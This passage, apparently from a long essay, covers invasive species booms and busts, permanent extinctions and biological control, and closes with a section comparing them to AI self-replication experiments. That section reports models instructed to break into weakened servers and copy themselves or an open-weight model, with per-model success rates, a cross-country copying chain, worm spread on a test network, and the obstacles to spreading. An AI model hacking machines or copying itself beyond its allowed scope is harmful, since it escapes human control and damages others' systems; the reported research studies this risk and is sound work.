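The basic equation treats the invaders as one well-mixed population, but real invaders must spread across the land. If a species spreads only by short, random movements, the standard formula has its edge advancing at a constant speed of 2√(rD), where D measures how far individuals move (Liebhold and Tobin, 2008, *Population Ecology of Insect Invasions and Their Management*). The invaded area then grows with the square of time, so doubling the lag from 10 to 20 years makes the area four times as large. With unlimited exponential growth, the same extra ten years would multiply the population by about 1,000. Long-distance jumps speed up the spread by founding new colonies ahead of the edge. Argentine ants spread about three times as fast with such jumps as without them. Enemies must also spread across the land, so the lag can differ from place to place.

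The equation also lets even a tiny population grow, whereas real ones often die out by chance or because individuals need others of their species to survive or reproduce. Port inspectors in the United States intercepted the European spruce bark beetle 286 times between 1985 and 2001, yet it has never established itself there. Liebhold and Tobin attribute this to the beetles' need to attack a living tree in large numbers. Enemies can eliminate a population of such a species without killing every individual, by reducing it below the number at which it can sustain itself.

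The model also holds r and h fixed, although evolution in the invaders and their enemies can change both during the boom. K may change too. For a parasite, K depends on how many hosts it can infect. Recovered hosts can catch the parasite again unless they are immune, and lasting immunity reduces the number of hosts available. A fixed K does not account for either effect, or for the loss of the reindeer's lichen.

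Enemies that breed on the invader cannot increase until it is common, so the delay before they respond depends partly on the invader's growth. Assuming that enemies always kill the same share of invaders ignores this, and it is the assumption that matters most for the delay. Fan and Wolkowicz (2020), in *Chaotic dynamics in a simple predator-prey model with discrete delay*, studied a predator that takes time to turn captured prey into new predators. Without the delay, predator and prey settle at steady numbers. As the delay grows, their numbers begin to cycle and eventually become chaotic.

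Other enemies can kill only a limited number of invaders a year, however many there are. Suppose that in the earlier example this limit is 100,000. If the enemies begin after 10 years, when there are 93,000 invaders, they kill them faster than the invaders can breed, and the invader is gone within two years. If they begin after 12 years, there are already about 290,000 invaders, which add more than 100,000 a year, so the population keeps growing to about 825,000. Two more years of delay can therefore determine whether the invader survives, whereas when enemies kill a fixed share, delay changes the size of the boom but not the level at which the invader finally settles.

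## Which losses from the boom are never recovered?

The longer enemies take to act, the more damage an invader can do, and some of that damage outlasts the invader's decline. A species that the invader has wiped out cannot return, however far the invader's numbers later fall. Simberloff and Gibbons argued against waiting for a crash because the invader may already have done lasting harm by then.

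Suppose an island has 10,000 birds of one species, and an introduced predator halves their number every year while it is abundant. If the predator crashes after five years, about 310 birds remain, and they could rebuild the population in another five years by doubling annually. If it crashes after 14 years, no birds are left. The predator booms and crashes in both cases, so we can't tell from an invader's decline alone whether the species it attacked survived. We also need to know how fast the invader killed them, for how long, and how many there were at the start.

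When an invader declines because it has eaten most of its prey, the decline is a sign of how much damage it has done.

### The brown tree snake on Guam

The brown tree snake, *Boiga irregularis*, reached the Pacific island of Guam shortly after the Second World War, probably in military equipment that Americans had salvaged from the New Guinea area. *The Role of Introduced Species in the Degradation of Island Ecosystems* (Fritts and Rodda, 1998) reports that it spread slowly from the harbour and reached the whole island by about 1970. In the north, its density peaked at about 100 snakes per hectare around 1985. In the south, officials had already stopped surveying birds and bats in the 1970s because there were none left to count.

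By early 1998, only three of Guam's 13 native forest birds survived in the wild there. The survivors were about 50 starlings in one urban area, a few hundred swiftlets in a single cave, and fewer than 20 crows, with one known breeding pair. Wiles and colleagues (2003), in *Impacts of the Brown Tree Snake*, analysed surveys of birds in all habitats from 1976 to 1998. They concluded that 12 species had probably stopped breeding on the main island and that eight others had declined by 90 per cent or more, at least in the north.

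The evidence that the snake caused Guam's bird losses is strong, although the invasion could not be repeated as an experiment. In *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake*, Savidge (1987) found that the birds' ranges shrank as the snake's range grew. Snakes attacked birds in baited traps at exceptionally high rates where wild birds had declined, but rarely or never where bird numbers were stable. Fritts and Rodda also considered pesticides and forest loss. Neither explained the losses well, because most of the birds disappeared long after the heaviest pesticide use, and nearly all of Guam's native species could live in disturbed forest.

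The snake's numbers in northern Guam did fall between 1985 and 1990, and many of the remaining snakes were emaciated. Adult females died at a high rate and few young snakes joined the population. The cause was apparently a shortage of food, with no sign that enemies had built up. From 1992 to 1996 the snakes' condition improved as their prey recovered, but this prey was mostly introduced rats and lizards. Snakes that had hunted in the trees at night began to hunt lizards on the ground by day. Fritts and Rodda estimated that the prey outweighed the snakes by about ten to one, and saw no reason why the snakes could not live on it indefinitely. The snakes are still there, and the US Geological Survey (2026) reports that their numbers rise quickly when prey becomes more abundant. If people returned birds to the forest without controlling the snakes, the snakes would probably eat them.

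The introduced prey also helps explain why so many birds disappeared completely. Rats and lizards kept the snakes numerous while the snakes ate the remaining birds, just as an invading plant can harm a native one by supporting more of their shared enemies. Fritts and Rodda point out that a snake limited to native species would have had virtually nothing to eat in northern Guam by 1985.

Losing the birds has changed Guam's forest. Many tropical trees depend on birds to eat their fruit and spread their seeds, and Future Earth's *Invasive snake has impacts that cascade through forests on Guam* describes research suggesting that the growth of new trees may have dropped by as much as 92 per cent. According to Discover Widlife, Guam has up to 40 times as many spiders as nearby islands without the snake. These changes would persist for some time even if the snake disappeared. Some of the birds could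 return, since several species also live on other islands and people kept the Guam rail and a kingfisher alive in captivity, but the Guam flycatcher lived nowhere else and is extinct.

The musk shrew, a second invader on Guam, had a much clearer bust. It was first found there in 1953 and had covered the island by 1958. In 1962, near its peak, there were about 15.5 shrews per hectare. By the 1990s, Fritts and Rodda estimated about 0.6 per hectare, and the snake had probably eaten many of them. A biologist who spent hundreds of hours trapping between 1962 and 1964 saw no ground-living lizards. By 1998 skinks were abundant, although some belonged to a newly introduced species. But the pelagic gecko was still missing from most of the area that the shrew had colonised first, while it remained fairly common on Rota, a nearby island without shrews.

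### Prey naivety

Prey naivety is a species' lack of effective defences against a kind of predator it did not evolve with. Before the snake arrived, Guam's forests had no predator that hunted in the trees at night. Birds could sleep on exposed branches with little risk, so natural selection had not favoured birds that hid or woke easily.

Fritts and Rodda describe a direct test, reported by Earl Campbell in 1996, that simulated a predator approaching two of Guam's gecko species at night. The house gecko, which people probably brought to the island in prehistoric times, fled in 76 per cent of trials, compared with 37 per cent for the native mourning gecko. The difference between the two species could have other causes, but the wider pattern on Guam is consistent with the result. Almost all the native forest species declined severely or disappeared, whereas Fritts and Rodda knew of no introduced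 species that had died out there.

Invaders can also lack defences against local enemies, but they still have populations elsewhere, whereas a naive island species may not.

Prey can lose their naivety about a new predator. Clout and Russell, in *Predators*, describe how brown anoles, a kind of lizard, began to perch higher in trees after people introduced a predatory ground-living lizard to their Caribbean islands. Adapting can only help a species that survives long enough to do it. Guam's swiftlets survived because snakes seem unable to climb the smooth ceiling of the birds' last cave, rather than because they adapted.

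### The Nile perch in Lake Victoria

Lake Victoria, in East Africa, had roughly 500 species of small fish called cichlids, most of which lived nowhere else. People introduced the Nile perch, a large predator, in the 1950s and early 1960s to improve the fishery. The perch stayed scarce for about two decades, then boomed in the 1980s. Cichlids had made up most of the lake's fish by weight, but within a few years they were rare in open water.

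Clout and Russell write that the perch apparently caused the extinction of hundreds of cichlid species. A common estimate is about 200. Nobody has an exact count, because biologists had not formally described many of the species before they vanished, and a few may survive in numbers too small to detect. Nutrients from farms and towns also made the water murkier and lower in oxygen over the same decades, so the perch may not be responsible for every loss.

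The perch has declined from its peak, largely because people caught so many. From the 1990s, some cichlids that had survived at low numbers became common again. This recovery in numbers involved only a small part of the original variety, and the extinct species had taken thousands of years to evolve.

People around the lake also came to depend on the perch for food and export income. Clout and Russell note that local people usually smoke the oily fish to preserve it, which increased the demand for firewood and the loss of forest around the lake. Many of them now have good reason to want the perch to stay.

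### The chytrid fungus and amphibians

The third invader is *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, a microscopic fungus that infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians and causes the disease chytridiomycosis. It probably came from Asia, and people spread it around the world, partly through the wildlife trade. Biologists identified it only in 1998, after many of its victims had disappeared.

In *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019) concluded from published records and the judgement of amphibian experts that the fungal disease had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species, or 6.5 per cent of all described amphibians. Ninety of these were confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 had lost more than 90 per cent of their numbers. The declines peaked in the 1980s, with a smaller peak in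 the early 2000s.

The apparent boom and bust is in the number of species starting to decline, not in the fungus. The fungus has already reached many of the most vulnerable species, which may partly explain why fewer new declines are occurring. It remains highly virulent, and it persists in the environment and in species that tolerate it. The review *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus* (2022) reports infections in 55 per cent of the 2,525 amphibian species sampled, and in 93 of 134 countries.

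Scheele and colleagues found early signs of recovery, usually small increases in a few populations, in 60 of the 292 surviving species with known population trends. A typical species that had lost more than 90 per cent of its numbers had less than a one in ten chance of recovering. Some frogs may be evolving resistance, and the University of Maryland reports that some species at El Copé in Panama can now live alongside the fungus. Any such change has come from the frogs, since there is no evidence that enemies of the fungus have built up.

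In a comment in the same journal, Lambert, Womack and colleagues (2020) challenged the figure of 501 after trying to reproduce the grades of evidence that Scheele and colleagues had given each species. By the original grades, the evidence for 11.6 per cent of the species was expert opinion alone, and only 4.6 per cent (23 species) had good sampling from before and after the decline. Using the published data table, Lambert and colleagues graded more than half of the species differently, and many fell to expert opinion alone. They could not clearly confirm the top grade for more than three-quarters of the 23 species. They did not dispute that the disease had done great harm, but thought it was still unknown how many species were affected, and which ones.

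Scheele and colleagues (2020) replied that the table was only a summary. They said they had based the grades on 454 references and expert knowledge, and that their critics had left out much of this evidence and so cast doubt even on some of the best-documented declines. They stood by the figure of 501.

The critics are right that outsiders can't check the total from the published table. *Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species* (Heard, Smith and Ripp, 2011) had already found that researchers had confirmed the disease in only 14 per cent of the threatened or extinct amphibians that official assessments linked to it. However, the fungus was unknown in 1985, so nobody could have tested frogs for it then, and a lack of confirmed infections is weak evidence that the disease was absent. The figure of 501 is best read as an expert estimate that could be wrong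 by a wide margin for individual species. Uncertainty about the total does not affect the conclusion that the fungus is still widespread and that most of its known victims have not recovered.

### What comes back when the invader goes

Successful eradication is like an extreme bust, so it shows what natives can regain when an invader disappears. According to *Globally important islands where eradicating invasive mammals will benefit highly threatened vertebrates*, people have attempted more than 1,200 eradications of invasive mammals on islands, with an average success rate of 85 per cent, and there is clear evidence that native species recover afterwards. Natives can therefore benefit greatly if they are still present or can return from elsewhere.

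The surrounding ecosystem may recover more slowly, or not at all. On some of the Aleutian Islands off Alaska, introduced foxes ate the seabirds whose droppings had fertilised the soil, and shrubs and other plants replaced the grassland. Clout and Russell warn that an island's ecological processes may take a very long time to return to their earlier state after people remove its rodents, if they ever do.

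Another invader may also take over the damage, as quagga mussels did when they replaced zebra mussels. On Little Barrier Island in New Zealand, feral cats were killing adult Cook's petrels, a threatened seabird. After people eradicated the cats, the petrels' nesting success fell, probably because the cats had been keeping down introduced Pacific rats, which raid nests. Nesting success rose sharply once people eradicated the rats too.

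On Macquarie Island, south-east of Australia, a decline in one invader made another more dangerous. Introduced rabbits supported a large population of feral cats, which probably drove the island's native parakeet to extinction. In the 1970s people released a virus that reduced the rabbit population, and the cats switched to eating seabirds.

### The share of extinctions that involve invaders

Blackburn, Bellard and Ricciardi (2019), in *Alien versus native species as drivers of recent extinctions*, analysed 935 species that had disappeared from the wild worldwide since 1500, using the Red List, the standard international database of threatened and extinct species. Non-native species were a listed cause for 300 of them and the only listed cause for 126. Native species contributed to only 28 and were never the sole cause. The Red List gave no cause for 461 species, so the share attributed to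 either group depends heavily on whether these are included.

The 2023 assessment by IPBES, an intergovernmental body that reviews biodiversity research for policymakers, gives a similar figure for the share of extinctions to which invasive species contributed. A 2016 study led by Tim Doherty of Deakin University covered only mammalian predators and linked them to the extinction of 87 birds, 45 mammals and 10 reptiles. Rodents contributed to 75 of these extinctions and cats to 63.

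| Extinctions counted | Invaders were one cause | Invaders were the only cause |
|---|---|---|
| Blackburn and colleagues, all 935 species | 32% | 13% |
| Blackburn and colleagues, the 474 with a listed cause | 63% | 27% |
| IPBES, recorded global extinctions | 60% | 16% |
| Doherty's study, birds, mammals and reptiles lost to mammalian predators | 58% | Not estimated |

These figures include only species that have disappeared everywhere in the wild. They leave out most of the birds Guam has lost, because those species survive on other islands, and any cichlids that vanished before anyone had described them. The listed causes also rest largely on expert judgement, so the percentages are approximate.

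### Where the losses fall

Most introductions cause no known extinctions. IPBES counts more than 37,000 established non-native species worldwide and has documented harm from more than 3,500, about one in ten. Blackburn and colleagues note that the effects of most introduced species seem negligible or are unknown. A few species account for much of the loss. Blackburn and colleagues attribute at least 134 extinctions to one predatory snail species that people released on Pacific islands.

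Islands cover 5.3 per cent of the world's land but have had 75 per cent of known bird, mammal, amphibian and reptile extinctions since 1500. Island species tend to have small populations, nowhere to escape to and little experience of mammalian predators. Lakes can isolate fish in much the same way. Scheele and colleagues found that amphibians with large ranges had declined less severely, perhaps because part of their range did not suit the fungus.

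On most continents, by contrast, invasive predators threaten comparatively few species, according to The Conversation. The main exception is Australia, which has lost at least 40 mammal species since European settlement began in 1788, but biologists still argue about the cause. In 2025 Wallach and Lundgren concluded that there was no compelling evidence that introduced cats and foxes were primarily responsible. *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe* (2026) rejects their data and analysis and argues that several lines of evidence strongly implicate the two predators in most of the losses.

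Permanent losses also depend on the type of invader. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* (2020) reports that introduced predators are far more likely than introduced competitors to cause extinctions. Introduced plants mostly harm native plants by competing with them, and have rarely caused a global extinction. The 39 plant extinctions in Blackburn and colleagues' count involved non-native species of every kind, including animals that eat plants. Competition may just take longer to eliminate a species, since long-lived plants can survive for decades after they stop producing enough seedlings to replace themselves.

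## What happens when people release enemies on purpose?

Natural enemies usually take a long time to build up against an invader, and some of the damage it does in the meantime is permanent. In the usual form of biological control, people choose an enemy that attacks the invader in its native range and release that enemy in the introduced range, so they don't have to wait for one to arrive by accident or for a local species to adapt. People have done this thousands of times. Most releases have failed to control the pest, some have controlled it for good, and a few have done great harm to other species.

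### How people choose and test an enemy

Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, describe the usual steps in a programme against a weed. Researchers weigh the likely costs and benefits, then collect insects, mites or fungi that attack the weed in its native range. They rear and test these candidates in quarantine and ask the authorities for permission to release them.

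Researchers run the tests mainly to find the candidate's host range, the set of species it can live on. If the candidate is an insect, they offer it a series of plants and record whether it eats them, lays eggs on them and completes its development. They can't test every plant in a country, so they start with the weed's closest relatives and move on to more distant ones. Specialised insects are more likely to accept close relatives, which share the traits the insects use to recognise their food.

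Laboratory tests often overstate the danger, because an insect in a cage may accept a plant it would ignore outdoors. Landcare Research's *New insights into predicting non-target impacts* warns that tests can therefore lead people to reject safe insects. South African researchers faced this problem with three leaf beetles they wanted to release against invasive nightshades. In the laboratory, the beetles developed on aubergines and on several native relatives of the weeds. An important argument for releasing them was that nobody had ever recorded them as pests of aubergines in their native range. One of the three now heavily damages its target weed across South Africa. *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019) reports only one known case in which this beetle attacked aubergines, in a private vegetable patch.

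People have to monitor a release to learn whether the enemy has established itself, whether the pest is declining and whether other species are being harmed. Most programmes have done little monitoring, so the published totals of successes and failures are less certain than they appear.

### How often it works

BIOCAT, the longest record for insect pests, is a database of insects that people have released against other insects. It covers 6,158 introductions in 148 countries up to 2010. In *Biological control of weeds*, Schwarzländer, Hinz and colleagues (2018) analysed 1,555 releases in 90 countries up to 2012.

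| | Insect pests (BIOCAT) | Weeds (Schwarzländer and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Releases that established a lasting population | 33% | 63% |
| Releases that greatly reduced the need for other control | 10% | 14% |
| Target species controlled in at least one place | 29% of 588 | 66% of 175 |

The last row makes weed control look better than it is, because Schwarzländer and colleagues counted a weed as controlled if a release had even a medium effect on it. BIOCAT counts an insect pest as controlled only if people afterwards needed other control methods at most occasionally or in small areas.

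The figure of 10 per cent for insects may be too low for current practice. Seehausen (2021) calls it conservative because it includes many poorly designed programmes. In the 1950s and 1960s, practitioners often released every enemy they could find with little study of what it ate or what conditions it needed. By the 1990s, more than half of the introductions led to an established population. But the figure could also be too high, because people are probably more likely to publish successes than failures, and some early reports of spectacular control came before the pest recovered.

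Even an enemy that survives in its new home usually fails to control the pest. Only about 31 per cent of the established insect introductions gave satisfactory control, and about 24 per cent of the established weed releases had a heavy impact. People had chosen these enemies because they looked promising. An enemy that arrives by accident may well do worse, so its arrival is weak evidence that a bust will follow. Even where control failed, the pest may still have benefited from losing its enemies, because the one that could control it may not have been introduced. For 55 of the 175 weeds, people had tried only one enemy species.

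Control can also be slow. Schwarzländer and colleagues note that an enemy may take many years to establish itself and decades to become common enough to reduce a weed. They generally treated releases less than about five years old as too recent to judge.

Biological control worked much faster against prickly pear in Australia. By the mid-1920s, these American cacti had overrun about 24 million hectares in the east of the country. In 1926, scientists began releasing the cactus moth, *Cactoblastis cactorum*, an Argentine species whose caterpillars eat the cactus from the inside. By 1933 the moth had destroyed most of the dense stands, and farmers could use the land again. After the cacti collapsed, the caterpillars briefly fed on melons and tomatoes in some places.

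Seven years is far less than the 50 to 300 years that local enemies seem to need to build up against an introduced plant. The parasite that researchers released against crazy ants in Texas took less than three years. These are among the best results, but they show that a well-chosen enemy can greatly shorten the response lag.

### Enemies that became pests

The worst outcomes came from animals that eat many kinds of prey. The giant African snail, a crop pest, became established in Hawaii in 1936. Agricultural authorities released 17 species of predatory snail there to control it and other pests. One of them, the rosy wolfsnail, *Euglandina rosea*, tracks other snails by their slime and eats them. According to Christensen, Cowie and colleagues (2021), in *Biological Control of Pest Non-Marine Molluscs*, mollusc biologists protested from the start, predicting that the predators would probably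 destroy the native snails without controlling the African one. They were right, but authorities went on introducing wolfsnails to more islands into the 1990s.

People released wolfsnails in French Polynesia, on Tahiti in 1974 and on Moorea in 1977. The forests there had dozens of species of *Partula*, a group of small tree snails. Nobody monitored either release, and the first surveys took place in 1980. According to Gerlach (2026), in *Extinction accounts*, the tree snails could not reproduce fast enough to replace those that were eaten. A single wolfsnail eats about 45 to 52 snails of their size in a year, while a *Partula* produces between 4 and 41 young, depending on the species. About three-quarters of the *Partula* species disappeared from the wild within a decade.

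Some species survive in captivity, and since 1995 biologists have found small wild populations of others. The wolfsnails declined after most of their prey had gone, too late to save most of the wild populations. Gerlach thinks the wolfsnails are now too scarce to eliminate the populations that remain, so conservationists are trying to re-establish captive species in the wild.

Cane toads also failed to control their target pest. In 1935 a Queensland government entomologist, Reg Mungomery, brought them from Hawaii to eat the beetles that damage sugarcane. Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown (2020) found in *A famous failure* that sugar production did not rise significantly after the release. The toads eat insect pests, but they also kill other predators of the beetles, eating ants and poisoning large lizards. Rats and other rodents that damage crops can eat toads without harm and may have become more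 common. These indirect effects probably cancelled out any benefit.

The toads' skin is poisonous, so they kill many of the native predators that try to eat them. Piper Lab's *Cane toads* lists the northern quoll, a rare carnivorous marsupial, among the species under threat, and says the toads have evolved to spread faster. Live Science's opinion piece *Everyone Agreed* says the first survey of their effect on Australian animals appeared in 1975, 40 years after the release.

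People released the small Indian mongoose on various tropical islands to kill rats in sugarcane fields. Clout and Russell report that the mongooses generally failed to control the rats but often reduced native wildlife. They may have failed partly because they hunt by day and rats are mostly active at night. New Zealanders made a similar mistake in the 1880s, when they released stoats and related predators to control rabbits. The rabbits remained, and the stoats contributed to the extinction or decline of several native birds.

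The harlequin ladybird, *Harmonia axyridis*, is a more mixed case. Growers and government agencies released this Asian beetle in North America and continental Europe because it eats large numbers of aphids, and it helps control them on some crops. But it also eats the young of other ladybirds and competes with them for food. It reached Britain from the continent in 2004, although Britain had never approved its release. The native two-spot ladybird declined in Britain and Belgium after the harlequin arrived.

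The cactus moth worked as intended in Australia but later became a threat elsewhere. In 1957 people released it on Caribbean islands to control native prickly pears that farmers regarded as weeds, and it reduced them. It later reached Florida, either on its own or on nursery plants from the Dominican Republic. There it threatens several native cacti, including the critically endangered *Opuntia spinosissima*. Suckling and Sforza estimate that about 87 native cactus species are at risk of attack, because the moth is spreading towards the south-western United States and Mexico, which have many more species. They say it is too early to know how most of these species will fare. Fifty years after the releases on Nevis and St Kitts, researchers had found no extinctions there.

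Scientists have looked for an enemy to release against the moth. Such an enemy might also attack native moths, or reach Australia and undo the moth's control of prickly pear there.

### How often released enemies do serious harm

Suckling and Sforza listed 512 insects, mites, fungi and nematodes that people had released against weeds up to 2012, and looked for reports of damage to other plants. About 92 per cent had caused no known damage. Another 7.6 per cent had damaged individual plants without reducing a population. Four, or 0.8 per cent, had harmed whole populations. These were the cactus moth and three beetles that attack native thistles. All four attacked close relatives of their target, and two did the harm in places where nobody had deliberately introduced them.

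The 512 species include some that never established and so could do no lasting harm. If about 70 per cent established, as Schwarzländer and colleagues found in their similar list, the rate among established species is about 1.1 per cent.

Hinz and colleagues found that 60 of 457 released enemy species (13 per cent) attacked plants other than the target weed. Whether an attack persists matters more than whether it occurs. In a spillover, an insect that has become abundant on the weed also feeds on related plants nearby but can't maintain a population on them, so the attack stops when the weed and the insect become scarce. In a sustained attack, the insect can live on the other plant indefinitely, with or without the weed. Hinz and colleagues know of no spillover that has reduced a whole population of another species.

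They also traced how the rates changed as testing improved:

- Until 1960, researchers either did no host tests or checked only that an insect would spare crops. About 18 per cent of the species first released in this period attacked other plants, and 12 per cent did so persistently.
- From 1961 to 1990, they increasingly tested close relatives of the weed, but usually relatives from its native range.
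- From about 1990, they also tested native plants of the region where they planned the release. About 10 per cent of the species released from 1991 to 2008 attacked other plants, and 1 per cent did so persistently.

Better testing probably explains much of this improvement, though stricter regulation may have contributed. Newer releases have also had less time to cause noticeable damage, and the fall from 18 to 10 per cent was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.061). Other evidence supports the tests more directly. Of 62 attacks that researchers had not predicted, 58 were on untested plants. Tests had wrongly cleared the plant in the other four, but none of these four attacks did significant damage.

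Early tests missed the risk that one of the thistle beetles, *Rhinocyllus conicus*, posed to native thistles. When people introduced it to North America in the 1960s, their priority was to protect crops and grazing land. They tested the beetle on only one native thistle, and only to see whether adults would feed on it. Its larvae now eat the seeds of several native thistles, and population models predict that it will bring Pitcher's thistle, a threatened species, closer to extinction.

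The famous disasters are a poor guide to the risk from a modern weed programme. They involved wolfsnails, toads, mongooses and stoats, which eat many kinds of animals, and modern host tests would count against any candidate with such a broad diet. The rate of 0.8 per cent does not show that generalist predators are safe, because the reviews cover only enemies of weeds.

Christensen and colleagues dispute the usual defence that the disasters happened in a more careless era. Trained entomologists carried out the Hawaiian releases under a regulatory system that had existed since 1944 and that its supporters described as highly effective. Weed scientists have a code of practice, but there is still no equivalent for releasing enemies of animal pests. In 2000, researchers released a parasitic fly in South Australia to control pest snails, after concluding that it was specific enough in its choice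 of hosts. They later found that they had misidentified the species, and the fly failed to control the snails.

Rare failures still matter partly because people make so many releases. If each new species carries a 0.8 per cent risk of serious harm, releasing 100 of them gives a 55 per cent chance that at least one will cause it. Engineers can usually withdraw defensive software that causes damage, but nobody can recall an insect that has been breeding in the wild for ten years. Released enemies also cross borders, so a release can harm countries that did not approve it. Hinz and colleagues found that 67 of the 457 species had spread or been carried by accident to other countries, and 14 of those had attacked plants that people did not want to harm.

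Refusing a release also does harm, because the weed keeps spreading. In *Successes We May Not Have Had*, Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues examined five insects that successfully controlled weeds in the United States. The original tests had either predicted the risk to other plants accurately or overstated it. Hinz and colleagues concluded that regulators would probably not approve any of the five today.

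### Myxoma virus and the Australian rabbit

An enemy that works at first can become less deadly as it and its victims evolve. Biologists have followed this most closely in the myxoma virus. The virus causes little more than a lump on the skin in its natural host, a South American forest rabbit, but in European rabbits it causes myxomatosis, which is usually fatal.

European rabbits had spread across Australia since 1859 and probably numbered hundreds of millions by 1950. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015) describes how scientists infected wild rabbits with myxoma virus at five sites in the Murray Valley between March and November 1950. The virus seemed to die out, as it had in earlier trials, but in December it reappeared and spread over much of south-eastern Australia, carried by mosquitoes breeding in floodwater. The main outbreak was over by April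 1951, and some places had lost 99 to 100 per cent of their rabbits.

The original myxoma virus killed about 99.8 per cent of infected rabbits, typically within 13 days, which gave mosquitoes little time to pick it up. Slightly weaker mutants left rabbits alive and infectious for longer, so more mosquitoes spread them. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* reports that within two years, strains that killed 90 to 99 per cent of rabbits had become dominant, although people were still releasing highly virulent virus. For the next 30 years, the most common strains killed 70 to 95 per cent, after an average of 17 to 29 days. Much weaker strains spread poorly because the rabbits' immune systems soon controlled them.

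Scientists measured these death rates in laboratory rabbits, which had not been exposed to the epidemic, so the fall came from changes in the virus. To measure changes in the rabbits, they gave a single strain to successive generations of wild rabbits from Lake Urana in New South Wales, where the population went through an outbreak every year. They chose animals that had no immunity from earlier infection. Over seven outbreaks, the share that died fell from 90 to 26 per cent, because survivors had passed on whatever helped them to control the virus.

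Lower mortality could let a rabbit population recover much faster. Suppose an outbreak infects every rabbit in a population of 1,000. At 99.8 per cent mortality, two rabbits survive, and the population needs about nine doublings to recover. At 90 per cent, 100 survive, and it needs a little over three doublings. At 26 per cent, 740 survive, and it recovers in less than half a doubling time.

But the virus also kept evolving. According to *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*, strains from the 1990s gave laboratory rabbits a new form of the disease in which the immune system collapsed. Some of these strains killed the rabbits faster than the 1950 virus had. The researchers interpret this as an adaptation to wild rabbits' growing resistance.

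Something similar happened in Europe, where a French landowner released a different strain in 1952. The disease killed about 99 per cent of Britain's wild rabbits after arriving the following year. By 1976, nearly 80 per cent of the rabbits from one British site survived infection with a moderately virulent strain. Highly virulent strains, which killed 95 to 99 per cent of laboratory rabbits, then became more common and made up nearly 36 per cent of British samples in 1981.

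The virus therefore became less deadly but still controlled the rabbits. Kerr and colleagues cite an estimate from the early 1990s that Australian rabbit numbers were perhaps 5 per cent of their former level in farming areas and 25 per cent in the drier rangelands. Some of that reduction came from farmers who poisoned rabbits and destroyed their burrows.

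## What can spreading AI do so far, and how far does it resemble an invading species?

The faster an invader multiplies, the harder its enemies must work to suppress it. Three experiments published in 2026 provide the first measurements of how fast an AI worm multiplies. In all three, the researchers told AI models to spread and made the target machines easy to enter.

A language model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. To copy itself, it has to gain control of another machine, transfer its weights and the software that lets it run commands, and start the copy. Some companies keep their models' weights on their own servers, while others publish open-weight models that anyone can download and run.

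In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on separate parts of this process. They concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat, although the models succeeded at many parts and were improving rapidly.

### Copying from server to server

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the whole process in more than 1,000 trials, reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). In a typical trial, the model had one machine to work from and a target running a web application with a single planted weakness. The model received one instruction, to break in and set up a working copy, and then worked without help. The trial counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

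| Model | Successful copies |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 of 48 (33%) |

These figures exclude trials in which the model refused the task. Counting refusals as failures lowers Opus 4.6 to 72 per cent and GPT-5.4 to 15 per cent. The Claude and GPT models installed a Qwen model rather than copies of themselves, because their own weights stay on their developers' servers. The 81 per cent therefore measures how well a strong model can break into a machine and set up a weaker one. Air and colleagues treat it as a guide to what open-weight models will be able to do as they catch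 up.

The Qwen models copied themselves, and their copies could make further copies. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 per cent of trials at the first step, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. If each copy had only one attempt, about one chain in 1,000 would complete all three steps.

In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B did complete such a chain. It started on a rented machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different weakness each time. The three hops took 2 hours 41 minutes, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports an average of about 50 minutes per successful hop.

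In the demonstration, each copy attacked one new machine, so the chain grew by one copy at a time and the time per hop was not a doubling time. If every copy kept making another every 50 minutes, the number of copies would double about 29 times in a day, and one copy would become more than 400 million. A worm would run out of suitable machines long before that. Its doubling time would depend mainly on how long it took to find each new machine, which the experiment did not test because the researchers gave the model the target's address.

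The targets also had no defences, and each stored the login details that the model needed to take over the machine. Real web applications rarely expose such details. The target needed one or more GPUs, the specialised processors that run large models, and only a small fraction of the servers exposed to the internet have suitable ones. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable, vulnerable servers would probably be the main obstacle. Copying the larger Qwen model means moving about 119 gigabytes, and security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that transfers this large would produce a lot of suspicious traffic on a monitored company network.

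### A worm on a test network

The second experiment tested a population of copies. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues described a worm that runs on an open-weight model small enough for a single GPU. In each of 15 trials, they released one copy into an isolated network and left it alone for seven days. The network had 33 simulated machines, including Linux and Windows machines and simple internet-connected devices.

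On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 machines and put working copies on 20.4, or 62 per cent of the network. Some lineages reached seven generations. Only 44 per cent of its attempts to exploit a machine succeeded. Most of the others failed because the model wrote faulty code, but where one copy failed, others could try again.

According to *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, the number of copies grew roughly linearly, then levelled off as the remaining machines proved harder to infect. Growth from one copy to about 21 is a little over four doublings, or one every day and a half on average, but linear growth has no constant doubling time. The growth may have been linear because the network was small. Each copy reserved a target before attacking it, so that no two would attack the same machine, and with only 33 machines the extra copies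 may soon have had few targets left.

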